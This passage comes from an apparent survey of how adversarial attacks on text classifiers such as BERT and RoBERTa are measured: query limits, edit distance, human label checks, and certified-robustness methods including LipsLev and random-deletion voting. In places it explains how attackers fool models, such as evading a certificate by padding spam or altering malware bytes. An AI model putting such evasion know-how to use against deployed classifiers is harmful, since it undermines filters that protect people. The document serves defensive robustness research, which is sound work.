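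The researchers therefore also asked ten volunteers to label altered texts, which the attacks had produced under a somewhat higher query limit. The volunteers gave the original label to 70.4% of LBA's film sentences and 90.6% of its IMDB reviews, close to GPT-4o's figures. LBA led its rivals by three to eight points on the film sentences, but this could be due to chance because there were only 50 original texts per dataset.

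A label check also needs the readers' accuracy on the original texts as a baseline, as in the survey by Dyrmishi and colleagues. Zhu and colleagues had two judges label 200 altered film sentences. The judges were right 76.7% of the time, compared with 81.2% for the originals, so the attack probably accounts for fewer than five percentage points of the error.

### Queries as a third quantity

Success also depends on how many times the attacker may query the model. Each point on the success–distance curve therefore holds only for a particular query limit, and a full description would give the share of inputs on which the attack can fool the model within ε edits and Q queries. Four papers tested TextHoaxer against BERT on film-review sentences.

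| Source | Query limit | Success | Words changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | 100 | 27.0% | 5.5% |
| Liang and colleagues | 100 | 37.0% | 4.9% |
| Yu and colleagues | 2,000 | 67.1% | 11.1% |
| *LBA* | 100 | 93.6% | 16.9% |

The success rates probably vary mainly because of the distance each paper allows, although the copies of BERT and the test sentences also differ somewhat. Zhu and colleagues count an attack as successful only if it changed less than 10% of the words, while the *LBA* results include texts with many more changes. Three of the four papers use the same query limit, so stating that limit isn't enough to make success rates comparable.

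A percentage limit on distance also limits how many queries are useful. The film sentences average 18 words, so a limit of less than 10% allows only one replacement in a sentence of that length. With 50 candidate synonyms per word, there are at most 900 versions to try. Raising the query limit from 100 to 1,000 increased LimeAttack's success from 29.2% to 39.3%. The attack used only 153 queries on average, though, so trying every version might reveal more successes.

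This rule allows no replacements in sentences of ten words or fewer. Liang and colleagues removed such sentences from one of their datasets for this reason. A study that kept them would have to count them as failures, so it would report a lower success rate even for the same attack.

The query limit can also affect how much better one attack looks than another. On news items, LBA changed 14.3% of words with 100 queries, while HQA-Attack changed 33.7%. With 300 queries, the figures were 12.7% and 14.9%, so LBA's lead shrank from 19 percentage points to two. The 100-query result is more relevant to an attacker who pays for each query or risks a ban, while a company testing its own model can use the larger limit.

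A query limit should also account for text length. *LBA* sets its limits according to how many queries TextFooler needs on each dataset, from 50–150 for film sentences to 400–1,000 for IMDB reviews. Liang and colleagues used a limit of 100 for every dataset in their main tests. An attack like TextFooler, which uses one query per word to find the important words, would reach that limit on a 133-word review before replacing anything.

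Papers don't always count the same queries. *RL-ATTACK* lists its averages of 13 to 16 queries in the same column as the label-only attacks' 1,000, which is a limit, not an average. Chen and colleagues warn that this isn't a fair comparison. Their averages also leave out the queries used to train the attack against the same BERT classifiers, which they consider minor because those models run offline. An attacker who had to train on someone else's online service would pay for those queries too, and might attract attention long before the first real attack.

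### A reporting table

A single table can hold most of the information needed to compare two attacks. In this invented example, a model classifies 400 of 500 test inputs correctly, and researchers run attacks C and D on those 400, allowing up to 200 queries and five edits per input. Readers then label 100 successful texts from each attack. The margins are 95% confidence intervals, in percentage points.

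| | Attack C | Attack D |
|---|---|---|
| Success within 1 edit | 20% ± 4 | 18% ± 4 |
| Success within 2 edits | 35% ± 5 | 36% ± 5 |
| Success within 5 edits | 40% ± 5 | 62% ± 5 |
| Success within 5 edits and 50 queries | 34% ± 5 | 21% ± 4 |
| After-attack accuracy, 5 edits | 48% | 30% |
| Average edits, all of the attack's successes | 1.75 | 2.55 |
| Average edits, the 150 inputs both attacks fooled | 1.70 | 1.60 |
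| Inputs that only this attack fooled | 10 | 98 |
| Average queries, including failures | 134 | 132 |
| Readers give the original label | 90% ± 6 | 70% ± 9 |
| Success within 5 edits × label kept | 36% ± 5 | 43% ± 6 |

Attacks C and D succeed about equally often with up to two edits, and D's advantage comes entirely from changes of three to five edits. If the attacker has only 50 queries, C does better. C also seems to stay closer to the originals by the usual average, but on the inputs where both attacks succeeded, D made slightly fewer edits.

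The margins reflect the limited number of inputs and labelled texts but not luck in the search, so an attack that makes random choices should be run several times. Zhu and colleagues averaged five runs and Liang and colleagues three, while Chen and colleagues give standard errors for their own attack. This information matters most when the lead is small. PivotAttack's success rate against a fine-tuned Qwen2.5 language model on Yelp reviews was 3.9% and the next best attack's was 3.7%, a difference of two reviews in a thousand.

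The label check changes the comparison between C and D the most. It reduces D's lead from 22 points to about seven, with a margin of error of roughly eight points, so D may not produce more valid adversarial texts than C. The researchers could narrow that margin by having readers label all 408 successful texts instead of 200. They should also have readers label the originals as a baseline.

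## Proving that no close sequence can fool a model

An attack can fail because the model is robust or because the search was too weak, and the success rate doesn't show which. In *CERT-ED*, Huang, Marchant and colleagues (2024) attacked a defended classifier of satirical news with CLARE, which can insert words as well as replace them. They counted an attempt as a failure if it reached a ten-minute time limit, and every attempt did, so the classifier's unchanged accuracy of 93.2% is hardly evidence of robustness.

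A model that resists one attack may also be vulnerable to another. *AdaptDel*, by Huang and colleagues, tested a model that had gone through a form of adversarial training on IMDB reviews. Its accuracy fell from 94% to 73.5% under CLARE and to 10% under TextFooler. *RS-Del* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2023) reports that other researchers broke six of the nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018 months before the conference, a leading one in machine learning, took place.

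A certificate replaces the search with a proof. For an input x and a number of edits k, it guarantees that

f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ with d(x, x′) ≤ k.

An input's certified radius is the largest k for which a method can prove that no change of k edits or fewer alters the model's prediction. If the radius is 3, no attack with three edits or fewer can change the prediction, including attacks not yet invented. Certified accuracy at k is the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly and whose certified radius is at least k.

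### Bounds from below and above

Robust accuracy at k is the share of inputs that the model classifies correctly and that no attack within k edits could change. A successful attack proves that an input doesn't belong in this group, and a certificate proves that it does. Some inputs have neither, so

certified accuracy ≤ robust accuracy ≤ after-attack accuracy.

Abad Rocamora and colleagues measured all three for a small network that reads news items letter by letter and assigns each a topic. Its accuracy without an attack was 74.80%. For one-character edits, its certified accuracy was 38.80%, and its accuracy under Charmer, a character-level attack the same group published in 2024, was 62.20%. The group also tested every possible single edit, up to 85,686 altered texts per item, and found that the true figure was 62.07%. Per thousand items, Charmer therefore missed about one that a single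 edit could cause the network to misclassify, and the certificate left out about 233 that were robust.

Trying every text within two edits took too long, so only the bounds, 13.93% and 46.47%, are available for that distance. They imply that a perfect attacker with two edits could fool the network on between 38% and 81% of the items it originally got right.

### Limiting how much one edit can change

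The certificate in that example comes from LipsLev, a method that limits how fast the network's output can change. It starts from the margin g(x), the score of the predicted class minus the score of a rival class. Suppose one edit can never change the margin by more than G, known as a Lipschitz constant. Then

|g(x) − g(x′)| ≤ G × d(x, x′).

After k edits the margin is still at least g(x) − Gk. The prediction can't change while this is above zero, so the certified radius is

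r = g(x)/G, rounded down.

If the quotient is a whole number, the safe radius is one lower, because the margin could reach zero. Suppose a network gives "World" a score of 5.1, "Business" 2.4 and "Sports" 1.0, and G is 1. The margins are 2.7 and 4.1, which give radii of 2 and 4. The safe radius is the smaller one, 2, because three edits might be enough to put "Business" ahead.

Abad Rocamora and colleagues find G by working out a limit for each layer of the network and multiplying the limits. The first layer turns each character into a vector. One edit adds, removes or replaces a vector, so the limit is the length of the longest vector or the largest distance between two vectors, whichever is greater. The next layer slides a window of five or ten characters over the text. Each character appears in several windows, so the limit is the sum of the sizes of the weights for every position in the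 window. The last layer's limit is the size of the difference between the two classes' weights. If the three limits were 2, 1.5 and 0.5, G would be 1.5.

Ordinary edit distance can't compare the sequences inside the network, because they consist of vectors instead of characters. The researchers therefore use a variant called ERP distance. Replacing one vector with another adds the distance between them to the total, and inserting or deleting a vector adds its length.

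Multiplying the limits gives a valid G, but it is usually far too large, because a single edit is unlikely to have the worst possible effect on every layer at once. For ordinary networks trained on SST-2 film reviews, G ranged from 129 to 2,850 and the certified accuracy was zero. The researchers therefore divide each layer's output by its own limit during training, which keeps G at 1 or below. On SST-2, this reduced accuracy from 86–89% to 63–67%.

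They also tried penalising a large G during training. With the strongest penalty, one network had an accuracy of 56.2% and a certified accuracy of 55.7%, compared with 62.8% and 7.3% for the network with scaled layers. But always choosing the same label would be right about 55.7% of the time on this data, so the first network had learned almost nothing. A model that ignores its input is perfectly robust, so it can have a higher certified accuracy than a model that has learned the task.

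The table shows the main results for LipsLev, in percent. The researchers measured vectors in three ways, and each row reports the one with the highest certified accuracy for one edit.

| Dataset | No edits | One edit: certified | One edit: exact | One edit: after Charmer | Two edits: certified | Two edits: after Charmer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News topics (AG-News) | 74.8 | 38.8 | 62.1 | 62.2 | 13.9 | 46.5 |
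| Film reviews (SST-2) | 69.7 | 18.7 | 45.2 | 45.3 | 1.8 | 26.1 |
| Film reviews (IMDB) | 74.6 | 31.4 | 67.4 | 67.4 | 5.9 | 59.8 |
| Fake news | 98.0 | 91.3 | 92.0 | 92.0 | 75.3 | 79.3 |

With one edit, Charmer's figures nearly match the exact ones on every dataset, so almost all of the gap comes from the certificate. With two edits, the bounds are four points apart on the fake news dataset and 54 on IMDB.

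The fake-news results in the table cover only 50 articles. On a larger sample of 1,000, the network's accuracy was 95.9%, and its certified accuracy fell as the radius grew:

| Character edits | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certified accuracy | 88.9% | 76.0% | 56.3% | 38.5% | 24.1% | 4.3% |

LipsLev needs only one run of the network, which took less than 0.02 seconds per text. Charmer took 2 to 74 seconds, and trying every single edit took between 2 seconds and 20 minutes. The paper describes LipsLev as four to seven orders of magnitude faster than exhaustive checking and interval bound propagation, but the timings it reports imply three to five.

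The main limitation is the type of network. These models have a single convolutional layer, and adding more lowered both their ordinary and certified accuracy. The method doesn't work for transformers, the design behind BERT and today's large language models, because there is no upper limit on how fast their output can change as the input changes.

### Voting on shortened copies

Random deletion works with any classifier, including a transformer. *RS-Del* introduced it for two classes, and *CERT-ED* extended it to any number. The procedure has four steps:

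1. Delete each token with probability p, often 90% or more, and keep the rest in order.
2. Let the classifier label the shortened copy.
3. Repeat this 1,000 times and output the most common label.
4. Label another 4,000 copies to estimate each label's share of the votes, and calculate the radius from those shares.

The classifier also trains on shortened texts, since an ordinary one would do badly with most of the words missing.

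Deleting tokens protects against insertions and substitutions because an altered token has no effect on the copies it is deleted from. For example, "it is legal to park here at night" and the version with "illegal" differ only in the third word. When that word is deleted, the two sentences produce the same copies with the same probabilities. If p is 0.9, this happens 90% of the time, so no label's share of the votes can differ by more than ten percentage points between the two sentences.

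An inserted word works in much the same way, because removing it makes the two texts identical. A deleted word is the same case with the texts reversed. Substitutions are the worst case for the proof, because each text contains a word that the other lacks.

With r substitutions, all the affected words disappear with probability p^r, so a label's share can change by at most 1 − p^r. Let μ₁ be the winning label's share and μ₂ the runner-up's. The winner stays ahead if

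μ₁ − (1 − p^r) > μ₂ + (1 − p^r),

and solving for r gives the certified radius,

r = log(1 − (μ₁ − μ₂)/2) / log p, rounded down.

If the vote is 95% to 5% and p is 0.9, the formula gives 5.67, so the radius is 5. The same reasoning gives a radius of 21 against an attacker who can only delete tokens and 6 against one who can only add them. A bank client, who can add purchases but not alter old ones, is therefore only slightly easier to certify against than an attacker who can make any edit.

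The formula also sets a ceiling on r that depends only on the deletion rate. Even if the vote is unanimous, r can't exceed log(½)/log p, which is 6 edits at a rate of 90%. This ceiling matters for the malware results in *RS-Del*, where Huang and colleagues classified Windows programs as malicious or harmless from their raw bytes, with each byte as a token. Without deletion, the model's accuracy was 98.9%.

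| Deletion rate | Accuracy | Median certified radius | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 97.1% | 6 bytes | 6 |
| 95% | 97.8% | 13 | 13 |
| 97% | 97.4% | 22 | 22 |
| 99% | 98.1% | 68 | 68 |
| 99.5% | 96.5% | 137 | 138 |
| 99.9% | 83.7% | 688 | 692 |

At every rate, the median radius is at or just below the ceiling, so the vote must have been almost unanimous for most programs. In effect, the researchers set the radius when they chose the deletion rate, and what matters is how much of a program can be deleted before the model stops recognising malware. Here, deleting 99.5% of the bytes lowered accuracy by about two percentage points. On a second collection of programs, accuracy fell much further, from 98.9% to 86.9% at a deletion rate of 99%. The paper's best-known result is a certified accuracy of 91% at a radius of 128 bytes.

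Malware authors want their programs to pass as harmless and have little reason to make harmless programs look malicious. The researchers therefore also tested a vote that favours the label "malicious". At a deletion rate of 99.5%, this raised the median radius for malware to as much as 582 bytes without reducing accuracy. By the formula, a radius that large is possible only if about 5% of the votes are enough to label a program malicious. With that threshold, a harmless program could have a radius of at most about 11 bytes.

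### Results on text

Text tolerates much less deletion than a program file. If a four-word question loses 90% of its words at random, 66% of the copies are empty, and the vote mostly reflects the label the model gives to an empty input. Longer texts can lose a larger share of their words and still make sense, so AdaptDel deletes more from them. On IMDB, it deletes 90% of the words in reviews of up to 230 words and keeps an average of 23 words from anything longer. A 920-word review therefore loses 97.5% of its words, which raises the ceiling from 6 edits to roughly 27.

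The proof is harder when the deletion rate varies, because adding a word to a text also changes that rate. But the limits on the vote shares depend only on the lengths of the two texts and of their longest common subsequence. The algorithm can therefore check every combination of insertions, deletions and substitutions up to a given total without looking at individual texts.

A second version, AdaptDel+, groups texts by length and searches for the best number of words to keep for each group. The table compares both versions with CERT-ED, which always deletes 90%. All three methods use RoBERTa and count edits in words. Each cell gives accuracy without an attack, followed by the mean certified radius.

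| Dataset | Average words | RoBERTa alone | CERT-ED | AdaptDel | AdaptDel+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp reviews, five ratings | 134 | 69.3% | 58.6%, 0.75 | 57.0%, 0.99 | 56.2%, 0.77 |
| IMDB reviews | 231 | 93.5% | 88.3%, 2.35 | 88.0%, 2.86 | 88.1%, 2.77 |
| Spam emails | 228 | 98.0% | 97.8%, 5.03 | 97.7%, 6.25 | 96.9%, 12.35 |
| Unreliable news | 270 | 99.2% | 98.2%, 4.94 | 97.9%, 5.65 | 95.1%, 10.69 |

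(The paper's own table labels the IMDB results "SpamAssassin" and the spam results "Yelp", but its other tables show which is which.)

Huang and colleagues report that adapting the rate increased the mean radius by more than 50% on average. Most of that gain came from AdaptDel+ on spam and unreliable news, where it more than doubled the radius. On the two sets of reviews, it increased the radius by 3% and 18%. The median radius on Yelp was zero for every method, so for at least half of those reviews the classifier was either wrong or had no guarantee against even a single edit.

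A larger certified radius also didn't make the model harder to fool in practice. After TextFooler attacked 200 IMDB reviews, accuracy was 48.5% for AdaptDel, which has the larger radius, and 53.0% for CERT-ED, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

The guarantees from random deletion are weaker than those from LipsLev in two respects. They hold with 95% confidence, because 4,000 copies give only an estimate of the vote. They also apply to the vote and not to the original classifier, so getting the protection requires classifying a thousand copies for every prediction. The methods in the table took about two to five seconds to certify one text on a high-end graphics processor, hundreds of times longer than LipsLev needed for its much smaller networks.

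In exchange, random deletion gives much better results on news topics. CERT-ED with a deletion rate of 80% was 93.3% accurate and had a median radius of two words, while LipsLev was 74.8% accurate and could certify only 38.8% of items against one character edit. A radius of two words covers every single-character edit, since such an edit can at most split a word or join two, which counts as two word edits.

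Abad Rocamora and colleagues found the opposite when they applied random deletion to their own small networks. On news topics, it lowered accuracy to 48.2% and certified only 4.6% of items against one edit. But they seem to have used networks that were never trained on shortened texts, and random deletion needs that training to work well.

### What a certificate leaves out

A certificate covers every sequence within its radius, including those whose correct label differs from the original's, as in the handwritten-digit tests by Tramèr and colleagues. *RS-Del* gives the example of "He likes cat", which is one word away from "He hates cat". If a sentiment classifier labels the first sentence correctly with a certified radius of one word, it must give the second sentence the same, incorrect label.

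The edit distance between texts with different correct labels limits the certified accuracy of any good classifier. Suppose two such texts are d edits apart and the classifier gets both right. Their certified radii must add up to less than d, because otherwise some text would lie within both radii and need both labels. For "this was a good movie" and "this was a bad movie", d is 1, so both radii must be zero. Low certified accuracy on short reviews is therefore partly a sign that the model responds to the words that determine the label.

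CERT-ED also lost less accuracy on spam (0.2 percentage points) than on IMDB (5.2). Huang and colleagues attribute this to the way a single word such as "not" can decide the sentiment of a review. Spam and fake news usually contain evidence throughout the text, so a large radius makes more sense for them. Other researchers certify robustness only to synonym replacements, which excludes replacing "likes" with "hates" but doesn't cover insertions.

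Outside the radius, a certificate guarantees nothing, even for texts with exactly the same meaning. At a deletion rate of 90%, no text can have a radius above six words, so a spammer can get beyond it by adding one harmless ten-word sentence. Rewriting a whole message usually takes many more edits than that. The malware certificates also cover only small changes, with a median radius of 137 bytes, or about 0.06% of a typical file. When the researchers put no limit on the number of changes six published attacks could make, four of the attacks produced programs well outside any distance the method could certify.
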